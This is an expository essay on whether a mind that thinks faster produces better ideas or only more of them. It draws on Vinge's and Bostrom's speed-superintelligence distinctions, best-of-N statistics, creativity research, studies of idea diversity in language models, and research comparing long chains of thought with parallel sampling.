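# Whether Faster Thinking Produces Better Ideas or Only More of Them

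## What the question asks

The question is whether a mind that thinks faster, but is otherwise unchanged, has better ideas or only more of them. The answer matters for forecasts of artificial intelligence's effects, because a computer program may run many times faster than a brain, and forecasters often treat that speed as a source of insight.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) distinguished two ways a mind might surpass a human one. "Weak superhumanity" is a human-level mind running fast. "Strong superhumanity" is more than a higher clock speed, though Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what it would be. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned only the weak kind.

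That passage contains two thought experiments. In the first, a prisoner is locked in a house by jailers who think a million times more slowly. Vinge argued that over a few years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" to the jailers that led to freedom. (Three such years would take about a minute and a half on the jailers' clock.) In the second, a dog's mind runs at very high speed, and Vinge asks: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a millionfold pace, the thousand years would pass in less than nine hours. Vinge plainly expected the answer to be no, but he added in brackets that the result might be different if the dog's mind were "cleverly rewired" first and then run fast. Later writers have disagreed about the dog example, and *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) uses it to argue against forecasts of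 runaway machine intelligence.

So speed alone is enough to free the prisoner but doesn't help the dog, and any account of fast minds has to explain why.

Nick Bostrom (2003), a philosopher at Oxford, made the same distinction in a guide to transhumanism, the movement that favours enhancing human beings through technology. His example of the weak kind was an upload, a human mind copied onto a computer. An upload running at a thousand times the speed of a brain would think "a thousand times more thoughts" in a given interval. This claim covers only the number of thoughts and leaves their quality open.

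In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, summarised them in *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that can be split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans, in practice, cannot.

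Grace offered a more everyday version, in which a baker can improve by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better cakes. The three are easy to tell apart with cakes, because every cake feeds somebody and a hundred ordinary ones don't add up to a fine one. Ideas are different because nobody needs the same theorem twice, a single good idea can make up for a hundred bad ones, and one idea can be used to develop the next. Thinking faster or having more ideas might therefore lead to better ideas, and the dispute is over when that happens and to what extent.

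### Clock time and thinking time

Clock time is time as the outside world measures it, and thinking time is how much thinking a mind does in it. A speed-up multiplies the number of thinking steps a mind completes per hour of clock time and changes nothing else about the mind. A tenfold (10×) speed-up fits ten hours of thinking time into one hour of clock time.

To evaluate the claim that a faster mind would do better, we need to know whether the fast and slow minds get the same thinking time or the same clock time.

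Given the same amount of thinking time, a fast mind goes through the same steps as a slow one and has the same ideas, sooner. Grace reckons that a person running at 10× would look up a figure on the internet ten times faster. The figure would still be the same. *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a theoretical paper from 2012, treats it as a real difficulty whether a program is more intelligent than another that responds identically to every input but more slowly. Part of the difficulty is that "intelligent" covers both speed and how good the thinking is. It helps to keep the word "ability" for how good a mind's thinking is for a given amount of thinking time, which is roughly what Bostrom means by "quality". The two programs then have the same ability but different speeds.

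If both minds have the same amount of clock time, the faster one gets more thinking done and may well do better. Most IQ tests, for example, are timed, as *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) points out, so a speed-up would raise a candidate's score even if nothing else about the candidate changed.

Forecasters also tend to compare minds by what they do in the same amount of calendar time, since they want to know what will have happened by some date. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes AI systems that spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics only five years old, and that work on a single problem for thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. One mind would need a speed-up of 200,000 to do a million years of study in five. The forecast doesn't depend on any one system running that fast, because its systems also run in parallel, but a million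 years of study divided among many systems is not obviously worth the same as a million years done by one.

In a fixed amount of clock time, a faster mind does more thinking. A mind running at 50× for one week does as much thinking as the same mind running at 1× for fifty weeks, so the question is what the other forty-nine weeks of thinking accomplish. This is a much more familiar question, because people and programs are routinely given different amounts of time for the same task, whereas nobody has met a person who thinks at 50× speed.

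Extra thinking time does not guarantee better ideas. *Can Intelligence Explode?* says that more computation leads to more intelligent decisions only if the decision method uses it well. Many AI programs are "anytime" algorithms, which have an answer ready whenever they stop and a better one the longer they run. Some of these reach the best possible answer on simple, well-defined search and planning problems in the limit of unlimited computation, but they level off short of it on more realistic problems, usually ones that involve learning.

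One fast week also differs from fifty slow ones because the rest of the world doesn't speed up. According to the same paper, speeding up a mind's surroundings has the same effect as slowing the mind down, and makes for decisions that are "more informed but less reasoned". Speeding up the mind does the opposite, allowing more reasoning for each piece of news from outside. Some of that news is feedback, which shows whether an idea works, such as the result of an experiment or a check of a proof. A mind at 50× that waits a day for an experimental result experiences it as fifty days, and a mind at 1× with fifty weeks could run many more experiments. How much this matters must depend on the problem. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites general relativity as a great advance that Einstein did not make just by piling up data.

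### Four meanings of "better"

Even with an agreed measure of speed, "better ideas" can mean at least four things, and faster thinking can deliver some of them without the others. A small invented example is enough to distinguish them.

Suppose a mathematician has a 40-hour working week to prove a conjecture. Each attempt takes her four hours and tests one idea, produced independently of the others, as if drawn at random from the ideas she is capable of having. Suppose also that one in 200 of her attempts would succeed. At 1× speed, she makes ten attempts in the week. At 50×, she has 2,000 hours of thinking, about a working year, and makes 500.

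**A higher average.** Her average idea is no better at 50×. Each attempt still has one chance in 200 of succeeding, and she now has close to 500 failures a week instead of ten. Many of them will have been dead ends that could not have led to a solution. Greater ability would raise the average. A colleague who succeeds with one attempt in ten has a 65 per cent chance of a proof within ten attempts, at ordinary speed. The average could also rise if the mathematician learned from her failures, but then her attempts would no longer be independent, as this example assumes.

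A 50× speed-up greatly improves the best idea she is likely to have in a week. It raises her number of attempts from ten to 500, and her chance of at least one success from about 5 per cent to about 92 per cent. In mathematics, the best idea is often the only one that counts. The gain depends entirely on the week being fixed. If she instead stops after forty hours' worth of thinking, her chance is about 5 per cent at either speed, though at 50× she finishes in 48 minutes of clock time.

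To benefit from the best of 500 ideas, she also has to recognise it. She can check a finished proof, but if she were choosing which of 500 research topics to pursue and had no way to check them, the result would depend on her discernment. Discernment here is the correlation between her judgement of ideas and their true quality, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 1 she always picks the best topic, but at 0 she picks at random, and her choice is on average no better than if she had thought of only one. Thinking of more topics could therefore improve her best idea without her ever acting on it.

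Fifty mathematicians of the same ability, working for a week at 1×, would also make 500 attempts. This is parallel thinking, in which separate lines of thought run side by side and come together at the end. In practice, fifty people would probably try some of the same approaches and lose time comparing notes. The parallelisation exponent expresses such losses as the power to which one raises the number of workers to get their joint output. With an exponent of 1, fifty people do fifty times the work of one person, and with an exponent of 0.5 they do about seven times as much. Grace suspects that a comparable fast mind could match a group at anything, but that depends on what groups are good for.

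**A better idea by a given deadline.** If the mathematician starts at nine on Monday and somebody wants her best approach by ten, at 50× she has worked through a dozen approaches and at 1× she is still on her first. The fast version has this advantage even if both versions eventually do the same amount of thinking and reach the same ideas. It helps win races, patents and timed exams, but its size depends heavily on the deadline. At the end of the first week, the fast version has a 92 per cent chance of having found a proof, compared with 5 per cent for the slow version. After fifty working weeks, the slow version has made 500 attempts and reached 92 per cent too, while the fast version is almost certain to have succeeded.

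The most ambitious meaning of "better" is **an idea the mind could not otherwise have reached at all**. This meaning seems to lie behind talk of AI solving problems that have defeated humanity. A proof found this week instead of next year doesn't qualify. But suppose a conjecture can be resolved only through 150,000 hours of serial thinking, in which each step needs the result of the one before. At 1× that is seventy-five working years, longer than almost any career. At 50× it is eighteen months. Fifty colleagues working at 1× would be little help, because they couldn't work on the steps in parallel. Enough speed can therefore bring a previously unreachable idea within a mortal thinker's reach.

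But the proof might instead require a concept that she cannot form, in which case the extra time would help her no more than the thousand years helped the dog. Bostrom doubted that problems could always be divided cleanly into those that are too long and those that are too hard, since a person who lived long enough, made no errors and had plenty of scrap paper could in principle carry out any computation that a computer can.

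## How the best idea improves as ideas multiply

Most ideas vary in quality by degree, unlike the mathematician's attempts at her conjecture, which could only succeed or fail. A research plan or product design may be poor, decent or excellent, and someone who can pursue only one cares how good the best one is. The best idea is generally better when there are more to choose from. How much better depends on how quality varies from idea to idea and on whether the later ideas are really new.

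### The best of N

Suppose again that each idea is an independent draw, this time from a fixed distribution of quality. A speed-up adds draws and leaves the distribution alone. If F(z) is the chance that one idea is no better than z, the chance that all N ideas are no better than z is F(z)^N, which can only shrink as N grows. The expected quality of the best idea therefore never falls. On average, the best of ten ideas beats 91 per cent of the ideas the mind could have had, and the best of 1,000 beats 99.9 per cent. (The general formula is N/(N + 1).)

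The difference in quality between the idea at 99.9 per cent and the one at 91 per cent depends on the upper tail of the distribution, where the rare excellent ideas are. The best of N ideas lies roughly at the level that only one idea in N exceeds. The standard deviation measures spread, and on a bell curve about one idea in six is more than one standard deviation above average. The share of ideas more than z standard deviations above average shrinks roughly as e^(−z²/2). Setting that share equal to 1/N and solving for z gives z ≈ √(2 ln N). This formula overestimates z, giving 4.3 for 10,000 ideas when the true figure is 3.9, but it correctly shows that z grows slowly as N increases.

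Some quantities, such as wealth, have a much longer upper tail. If idea quality follows a power law, the share of ideas better than z shrinks only as z^(−a), and a smaller a makes extreme quality more common. Setting that share to 1/N gives z ≈ N^(1/a) for the best of N ideas. With a = 2, having a hundred times as many ideas makes the best one about ten times as good.

| Number of ideas | Best idea on a bell curve (standard deviations above the average) | Best idea on a power law with a = 2 (multiples of the average idea) |
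|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 8.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 89 |

On the bell curve, each tenfold increase in the number of ideas improves the best one by less than the previous increase did. If the mathematician's ideas followed this curve, her 50× speed-up, from ten ideas a week to 500, would move her best idea from 1.5 to 3.0 standard deviations above her average. On the power law, each tenfold increase multiplies the value of the best idea by about three, indefinitely.

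One formula covers both kinds of growth, as well as the case where quality has a ceiling. Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010), in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, assume that quality follows a generalised extreme value distribution with location μ, scale σ and shape ξ. The best of n ideas then follows a distribution from the same family, with its location raised by (σ/ξ)(n^ξ − 1). A positive ξ gives power-law growth, with ξ equal to 1/a. As ξ approaches zero, the best idea improves with the logarithm of n, somewhat faster than on a bell curve. A negative ξ gives a ceiling, which the best idea approaches as n grows. The researchers report that this family of distributions fitted data on ideas from real organisations reasonably well.

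Nobody knows which of these shapes describes ideas in general. The psychologist Simonton argues for a long, thin upper tail in *Scientific Creativity* (2021). He defines an idea's creativity as its originality times its usefulness times its surprise, each on a scale from 0 to 1, so a zero on any one makes the product zero. Most ideas then score close to zero and a very few score highly. Adding the three qualities would give something more like a bell curve, with middling creativity the most common. Simonton finds that implausible, because scientists spend most of their time applying what they already know. But his scale stops at 1, so the best idea can't keep improving as it would under a true power law.

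Citation counts suggest something between the two. *And, not or* (Michalska-Smith and Allesina, 2017) cites earlier work showing that they roughly follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve. If that logarithm has a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten papers typically gets about five times as many citations as the median paper, and the best of 1,000 gets about 26 times as many. But citations partly measure attention, which tends to go to papers that already have it, so the differences in quality may well be smaller.

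### What a better average is worth

If idea quality follows a bell curve, raising the average by one standard deviation raises the expected best idea by the same amount. For a mind with ten ideas, the expected best rises from about 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations above the old average. Without the higher average, it would need about 100 ideas, ten times as many, to do as well.

As N grows, it takes a larger multiple of ideas to match the same rise in average quality. A mind that already has 100 ideas would need about 26 times as many, and one with 1,000 would need about 50 times as many. Speed is therefore most valuable to a thinker who has had few ideas so far. Extra ideas help more under a power law, where doubling the quality of every idea is worth 2^a times as many ideas, or four times as many when a = 2, however many the mind has already had.

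A modest difference in average quality can produce a large difference among the best ideas. Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, compared 200 ideas for student products costing up to $50, which MBA students had produced in 2021, with 200 from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model released in 2023. College-age Americans rated how likely they would be to buy each product. The average likelihood was 40 per cent for the students' ideas, 46 per cent for GPT-4's when it received the same instructions, and 49 per cent when it also saw six successful ideas from earlier years. The spread of ratings was similar in all the groups. Yet GPT-4 produced 35 of the top 40 ideas and the students five. Since each side contributed 200 ideas, quantity doesn't explain the difference.

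A wider spread in quality also improves the best idea. With 1,000 ideas, the best is 3.2 standard deviations above the average, so widening the spread by a tenth raises it by about a third of a standard deviation. The worst ideas get worse, but the thinker can discard them.

### An experiment with four variables

The number of ideas, their average quality and the spread in quality determine how good the best one is. Someone still has to pick it out, so Girotra and colleagues add a fourth variable, discernment. They criticized earlier brainstorming research for mostly counting ideas or averaging their ratings, and for ignoring how good the best ones were.

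They tested the model on 44 students from a product-design course at the University of Pennsylvania, who worked in groups of four. Each student tried two formats. In the team format, the group worked together for 30 minutes. In the hybrid format, the students worked alone for 10 minutes and then together for 20. They invented products for a sports shop in one session and for student rooms in the other, and the researchers varied the order of both tasks and formats. The sessions yielded 443 ideas. A separate panel of 41 MBA students rated each idea's business value out of ten, and 88 college students rated how likely they would be to buy each product.

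The hybrid groups produced an average of 28 ideas, and the teams produced 12. (The researchers call this "about three times" as many, but the ratio of their averages is 2.4.) The hybrid groups' ideas also had a higher average score for business value, 4.79 against 4.52. Among each group's five best ideas, the gap was three times as wide, 6.03 against 5.18. The spread of quality did not clearly differ between the formats. Both kinds of group were poor at recognising their best ideas, and the hybrid groups lost much of their advantage when they chose which ideas to put forward.

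If idea quality follows a bell curve, going from 12 ideas to 28 should raise the best one by a little under 0.4 of a standard deviation, and the ideas were also better on average, which raised it further. The experiment does not show what happens when people think for longer, because both formats used two person-hours. Working alone produced more and better ideas in that time. The researchers point to familiar reasons why teams have fewer ideas: members wait while others talk, worry about how the group will react, or leave the effort to somebody else. A single fast mind would have none of these problems, so the comparison may be a better argument for using one fast thinker instead of a team than for more thinking in general.

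Advocates of brainstorming argue that a team makes up for its lower output because its members build on each other's ideas. Girotra and colleagues had judges record whether each idea shared its type of product, setting and main benefit with the idea just before it. Teams did build on previous ideas more often, but this didn't lead them to produce more ideas. The ideas that built on others were no better than the rest, and were worse by one of the two measures of quality. The task was half an hour of inventing products to sell to students, so the results are weak evidence about the serial thinking that a long proof needs.

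### People who have many ideas

Alex Osborn, the advertising executive who invented brainstorming, called it "almost axiomatic" that quantity leads to quality, and thought that logic and mathematics supported this. Simonton later turned the claim into a testable rule, based on the careers of eminent creators. His equal-odds rule holds that a person's successes rise in proportion to the number of works they produce, because each work has on average the same chance of succeeding.

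Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, write the rule as H = ρT + u, where H is a person's number of hits, T is their total number of works, ρ is the average hit rate, and u allows for luck and for differences between people. The rule also implies that the proportion of a person's works that succeed should not depend on how many works they produce. If prolific people had a lower hit rate, they would be sacrificing quality for quantity. A higher rate would suggest that they were better thinkers as well as more productive.

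The evidence from psychological tests is mixed. Jung, Wertz and colleagues (2015), in *Quantity yields quality when it comes to creativity*, showed 246 people aged 16 to 31 six abstract designs, for 45 seconds each, and asked them to write down everything the designs brought to mind. The number of responses correlated strongly (0.73) with creativity as rated by three judges. But the judges gave each person one overall score for the whole set of responses, so they may simply have been impressed by longer lists. The result also doesn't show whether people who gave more responses had a better best idea or just better ideas on average. The number of responses correlated only weakly (0.17) with the participants' creative achievements outside the laboratory.

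In *Not Quite Equal Odds*, Friis-Olivarius and Christensen (2019) asked 154 students in Copenhagen for unusual uses of a newspaper, a pencil, a towel, a brick and a shoe, with three minutes for each object, and had each idea scored separately. Students who had more ideas also had better ones on average, with a correlation of 0.32, where the equal-odds rule predicts zero. The link depended on openness to experience, a personality trait that earlier studies had connected with creativity. Among the least open third, average quality was about the same however many ideas they had, as the rule predicts. Among the most open third, it rose steeply with the number of ideas.

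Scientific careers fit the rule better, but individuals differ widely. Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed the records of 50 eminent American neurosurgeons to test for a pattern called the tilted funnel. If hit rates vary from person to person, the number of hits should vary much more among people with many papers than among people with few, so a graph of hits against papers should fan out to the right like a funnel on its side. The surgeons' records showed this pattern, with the trend line for highly cited surgeons (at the 80th percentile) rising by 4.3 more citations per paper than the line for little-cited ones (at the 20th). Some scientists are "mass producers", who publish many papers that few people cite, and others are "perfectionists", who publish rarely but almost always to great effect. Because all 50 surgeons were eminent, the sample leaves out people who wrote many papers without becoming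 well known.

None of these comparisons between people shows what would happen if one person sped up. The people who produce most may also be the most able, the most open or the best funded, and speeding up a slower colleague would raise only the colleague's output to match theirs. Suppose one scientist writes ten papers, and another writes 40 that are on average one standard deviation better. If the quality of each scientist's papers follows a bell curve, their best papers would be expected to score about 1.5 and 3.2 standard deviations above the first scientist's average. Speeding up the first scientist fourfold would raise her expected best to about 2.2, not the 3.2 predicted by comparing the two scientists.

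Comparing people with themselves avoids most of this problem. Michalska-Smith and Allesina collected nearly 200,000 papers published between 1980 and 2006 by more than 1,600 members of the US National Academy of Sciences, and compared each scientist's more productive years with adjacent, less productive ones. In the more productive years, a scientist's most cited paper tended to have more citations and the least cited paper fewer. The average paper did no better or worse. This is what one would expect from more draws from the same distribution.

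To test that explanation, the two ecologists shuffled each scientist's citation counts at random among that scientist's own papers and repeated the analysis. The shuffled careers showed almost the same pattern as the real ones, except that the best papers from real productive years had slightly fewer citations than the shuffled data predicted. This may be because a scientist who writes more papers in a year usually has less time for each. That would not be true of a scientist whose thinking had sped up, so the study may slightly understate the effect of a speed-up.

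This study is the best human evidence for the idea of repeated draws, but it has gaps. It did not measure the number of co-authors, which may be higher in productive years. The pattern of random draws may also not hold everywhere. Michalska-Smith and Allesina cite work by Sinatra and colleagues, who found that a scientist's most successful paper is equally likely to come at any point in the sequence of their publications. But Jung and colleagues mention a study of eminent composers which found that hits became more common with age, as they would if composers learned from their earlier work.

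### When ideas repeat

A scientist publishes at most a few dozen papers a year. A very fast mind might have many thousands of ideas on a single problem, and the later ones may closely resemble the earlier ones. As Girotra and colleagues point out, ideas that meet a similar need in a similar way are likely to be of similar quality, so they are not independent draws.

Even a partial resemblance among ideas lowers the expected quality of the best one. If quality follows a bell curve and the quality of any two of a mind's ideas has a correlation of 0.5, the best of 1,000 ideas is expected to be only 2.3 standard deviations above average. About 55 independent ideas would do as well, so the effective number of ideas is 55. Having 10,000 ideas would raise it to only about 190.

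Repetition can stop improvement entirely. Suppose a mind can have only 100 different ideas about a problem, each equally likely. Its first 100 attempts will turn up about 63 of them, and its first 1,000 nearly all. From then on its best idea stays the same, however fast it thinks. Vinge similarly expected any mind that never grows to resemble "a repeating tape loop" after a few thousand years. At his millionfold speed-up, a few thousand years of thought would take a day or two of clock time. A real mind probably has some ideas constantly and others almost never, so it would keep finding new ones for longer, at a falling rate.

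No one has lived long enough to test how the best idea improves as ideas multiply. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) cites experiments in which people who practised generating ideas every day settled into fixed patterns of thinking within days. Language models are easier to study because a researcher can give an unchanged model the same request thousands of times. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts an early, much-quoted case in which Si and colleagues had a model generate 4,000 research ideas, of which only about 200 were unique. If duplicates add nothing, the expected quality of the best idea falls from 3.6 standard deviations above the average to 2.7.

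The same slowing appears in mathematics. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), four models found 144 different valid strategies for a set of 20 problems on their first run. A second run brought the total to 167, and a third to 177. Only two of the 33 added strategies were missing from the study's reference set of known solutions.

Such counts treat an idea that comes up once the same as one that comes up 600 times. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) use a measure of variety that accounts for frequency, which they also call an effective number. A value of 3 means the answers are as varied as if three ideas came up equally often. They asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 answers compared time to a river. The effective number was 6.2 overall, but only 1.9 among the 617 answers that offered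 a single metaphor.

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to challenge a claim by Jiang and colleagues (2025) that language models have converged into an "Artificial Hivemind", whose answers to this request form just two clusters. Schaeffer's team accepts that the answers are concentrated but found one dominant metaphor and a long tail of rare ones. The tail matters a lot to someone looking for the best idea, because any of the 37 different comparisons in the 750 answers might be the best. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried. Nobody in this dispute has measured how often people given the same request would write about rivers.

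Deng and colleagues directly compared people with a model on ideas for fitness products. They asked 99 people, and 99 separate sessions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, for ten ideas each, and sorted every idea by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and the form of the product. The people's ideas covered 208 combinations of the three, and the model's covered 89. Most of the gap was there from the first idea. The first ideas of ten people covered about 14 categories on average, and those of ten sessions covered about 9. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a later and more capable model, the average was 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover 3, so the newer model began almost every session with nearly the same kind of idea.

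Much of the human advantage comes from 99 people knowing different things, and one person sped up 99 times would not have that variety. Comparing one person with one GPT-4o session is a better guide to what a fast mind would do. Deng and colleagues found that, over ten ideas, people and sessions added new categories at the same rate, about one per idea out of a possible three. Both tended to stay close to their earlier ideas, which psychologists call fixation.

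Remembering earlier ideas at least prevents exact repeats. Terwiesch and colleagues scored the variety of product ideas, with higher scores meaning more variety, and the students' ideas scored 0.77. GPT-4o scored 0.68 when it wrote long lists of ideas, each in a single session, but only 0.45 when every idea came from a new session with no memory of the others. This suggests that one mind thinking for a long time will repeat itself less than many copies of it that each start afresh. But more thought did not always help. When the researchers had GPT-4o take 100 ideas and make each one bolder, twice over, variety fell to 0.58, and many of the products ended up with added scents. A computer produced these scores by comparing the wording of the ideas. Deng and colleagues estimate that this method makes the gap between people and models look two to three times as large as it is.

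Terwiesch and colleagues measured the distance from each of the 200 student ideas to the most similar idea in a growing pool from GPT-4o. The average distance fell from 0.55 with 100 ideas in the pool to 0.48 with 1,000, and showed no sign of levelling off. Making the pool ten times larger thus cut the average distance by about an eighth. The student idea that was hardest to match was still 0.71 away.

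Researchers can get a model to repeat itself much less by changing how they ask for ideas. Deng and colleagues gave each session the point of view of a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. The model drafted ten short titles and revised them to be more distinct before writing anything out in full. With 83 participants on each side, the model's ideas covered 240 combinations and the people's covered 196. The same drafting and revising did not help people. In *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), Yu, Zou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read about a research topic and develop its proposals over several rounds. Sets of five proposals scored 8.3 for distinctness, compared with 6.2 when the model answered a single prompt. In *Cultural Alien Sampler* (2025), a GPT model inventing ideas for artworks repeated concepts from its other runs 74 per cent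 of the time when it could use any concept, and 59 per cent when it chose from a list.

Some of these remedies require only thinking time. A faster mind has plenty of it to go back over its ideas and make them differ from one another. But reading and other people's points of view come from the outside world, which does not speed up with the mind. Vinge thought a mind could avoid repeating itself like a tape loop only by growing, and a mind that grows no longer draws its ideas from the same distribution.

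## Problems where each step needs the one before

A mind can use extra thinking time to continue from the point it has reached, as well as to make fresh attempts. Serial thinking depends on continuing, as in the mathematician's proof that took 150,000 hours of steps that each depended on the one before.

Her fifty colleagues were little help because each would have had to work through the same early steps, so pooling their results would have got them no further. Thinking faster lets someone complete more dependent steps before a deadline, which extra attempts can't do.

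Computer scientists distinguish a computation's work, the total number of steps, from its depth, the longest chain of steps that each need the one before. Extra workers can share the work but can't reduce the depth. Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of a job has to happen in sequence, adding workers can't make the job more than 1/f times faster. When a tenth of a job is serial, a thousand workers finish it 9.9 times faster, and a million workers do hardly any better. One worker sped up 50 times finishes it 50 times faster, because the speed-up shortens every part of the job, including the serial part. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) applies these older ideas to machine learning and argues that some real tasks need more depth than current models have.

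### Finding a way through a graph

Language models allow a direct comparison between serial and parallel thinking. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before it answers, and each token (a word or part of a word) in the chain depends on the earlier ones. Researchers can have a model write one long chain, or many short ones independently, and then combine the short chains' answers, for instance by majority vote.

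Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, devised a task that strongly favours the long chain. A graph is a set of points, some of which are joined by lines. The solver receives a starting point s, two targets, t₁ and t₂, and a list of the lines in random order, and must say which one of the targets is connected to s. The graph has two separate halves of identical shape, and the points have random labels, so the only way to do better than guessing is to trace a route.

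In the simplest version, each half is a single path with L points, and s, t₁ and t₂ are at the ends of the paths. A solver that starts at s and looks up one neighbour after another needs L − 1 look-ups to be certain of the answer. A solver that makes (L − 2)/2 look-ups or fewer is right exactly half the time, however it chooses them. If each path has 100 points, the first solver needs 99 look-ups, and any solver limited to 49 does no better than guessing.

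This is because each path has 100 positions, and a solver with only 49 look-ups must leave two neighbouring ones, say 30 and 31, unexamined on both paths. It therefore can't tell whether the first part of each path continues into its own second part or into the other path's. Both arrangements fit everything it has seen but give opposite answers, so it can only guess at random, and a majority vote among random guesses is no more accurate than a single guess.

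A solver that stops early can't have explored the whole route, so this result may seem unsurprising. In the second version, called a bridge graph, the solver has enough steps to reach the target by the shortest route but still fails. A bridge graph is a string of d junctions. Two paths lead from each junction to the next, one of length l and the other 2l, and the solver can't tell them apart until it has gone l steps along one. At best it has an even chance of picking the short path first, so each crossing takes at least 1.5l steps on average.

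If there are many junctions, a simple search that backs up when it goes wrong will nearly always succeed with slightly more than 2ld steps. A solver with fewer than 1.5ld steps needs unusual luck, which becomes exponentially rarer as d grows. For any δ between 0 and 1, the probability that a solver with (1 − δ) × 1.5ld steps is right is at most ½ + e^(−0.75δ²d).

Suppose the budget is 20 per cent longer than the shortest route (δ = 0.2). The solver's advantage over chance is then at most 5 percentage points with 100 junctions and 0.25 points with 200. The number of votes needed to turn a small advantage into a reliable answer grows with the inverse square of that advantage. By this bound, going from 100 junctions to 200 multiplies the minimum number of short chains by about 400, while the long chain only has to double in length.

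Both results rest on a simplified model of reasoning in which each step looks up the neighbours of a single point. In a bridge graph, the solver can look up only points it has already come across. A real language model is given the whole list of lines and might process several at once. Mirtaheri and colleagues give reasons to think that transformers, the networks behind most language models, are limited roughly as the simplified model assumes, but they acknowledge that this model has no direct theoretical backing.

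They also prove a theorem about transformers themselves, which relies on a widely held conjecture in complexity theory. The conjecture is that circuits with a fixed number of layers (a class called TC⁰) can't solve every problem that a computer can solve with a very small working memory (the class L). If it is true, one chain of thought can solve any problem of this kind, provided its length can grow as some power of the size of the graph, but a majority vote among chains of fixed length has an accuracy close to 50 per cent on some graphs, even if the number of chains grows as a power of the graph's size. This is because a fixed number of steps followed by a vote still amounts to a circuit with a fixed number of layers. The theorem leaves out chains of intermediate length, which the simplified model covers.

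These proofs depend on the short chains working in isolation until the final vote. If every point on a path of 1,000 points had its own worker, and the workers could talk to one another, the worker at s would know where the path ends after ten rounds. In the first round, each worker learns from its neighbours which points lie two steps away. In the second round they learn which lie four steps away, and the distance keeps doubling each round. So the task is serial for solvers who only compare final answers, but a large team that confers at every step can finish it quickly.

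The experimental results matched the theory fairly closely. The researchers trained small transformers on bridge graphs up to five junctions deep, with added dead ends. Some models learned from examples of the shortest route, some from examples of any direct route, and some from records of a whole search, including wrong turns. At a depth of five, the models trained on whole searches found a valid route every time. Those trained on direct routes succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and those trained on shortest routes never succeeded.

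The shortest-route models succeeded only as often as guessing at every junction would, which is one time in 48 at a depth of three and one in 768 at a depth of five. At those rates, reaching 95 per cent accuracy would take about 110 attempts at a depth of three and about 1,770 at a depth of five, even with a perfect check on every proposed route.

Some of this gap comes from training, because a model that has seen only perfect routes never learns to recover from a wrong turn. When the researchers retrained a direct-route model on its own successful attempts, its chains grew longer, and its success rate at a depth of three rose from 21 to 92 per cent.

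They also tested three open reasoning models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), including one that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the output of its larger model R1. On a small bridge graph, all three did little better than guessing until their chains reached about 1,000 tokens. Voting among as many as 64 shorter chains didn't make up for the missing length. The models spent many of those tokens describing their general approach, so the threshold partly reflects how wordy they are.

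The evidence is less clear once a chain is long enough to be useful. Mirtaheri and colleagues report that, in their small models, one longer chain always beat several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. Yet they conclude that, past a certain length, adding more chains helps more than lengthening one, because the gains from extra length shrink.

### Why the measurements disagree

On more ordinary problems, researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether one long chain of thought works better than several shorter ones. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) trained a small model (1.5 billion parameters) to think for as many tokens as the user requested. On competition mathematics, a majority vote among shorter chains was "almost always worse" than one longer chain with the same total number of tokens.

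One of their examples suggests a reason. The problem reduced to finding the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. With 512 tokens, the model wrote the sum as 391,600 and answered 625.6. With 3,600, it wrote 291,600 and correctly answered 540. Words associated with checking and self-correction were about twice as frequent in the longest chains as in the shortest. Some of the benefit of length therefore came from catching mistakes rather than from reaching steps that a short chain had no room for. The budgets were only a few thousand tokens, so the model probably still had plenty to gain from thinking longer.

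Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, found that, for the same number of tokens, a set of fresh parallel attempts was much more likely to include a correct answer than one attempt revised repeatedly. To prompt each revision, they removed the model's final answer and added "Wait" or "Alternatively", repeating this 40 times. The models revised poorly, changing a wrong answer to a right one less than 10 per cent of the time. The 32-billion-parameter version of R1 kept its wrong answers in 72 per cent of cases, and two of the five models more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse.

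Being told to reconsider a finished answer is quite different from having more time from the start. Aggarwal and Welleck's model was given its token budget in advance and had been trained to fit its reasoning to it, whereas the models that Zeng and colleagues tested had already answered when they were told to reconsider. Zeng and colleagues also gave credit if any answer in the set was right, which favours a varied set. When each method had to settle on one answer, revision did help the R1 version up to about 10,000 tokens.

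Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, held the delay equal instead of the number of tokens. They filled the reasoning section of a version of R1 with a statement that it had finished thinking, so it went straight to writing a solution, and they collected many such solutions at once. For formal proofs, which a computer can check, this matched the accuracy of full-length reasoning with a seventh of the delay and a quarter of the tokens. On olympiad mathematics, where they chose answers by the model's confidence, accuracy was 55.8 per cent, compared with 54.1 per cent for full-length reasoning that took nine times as long.

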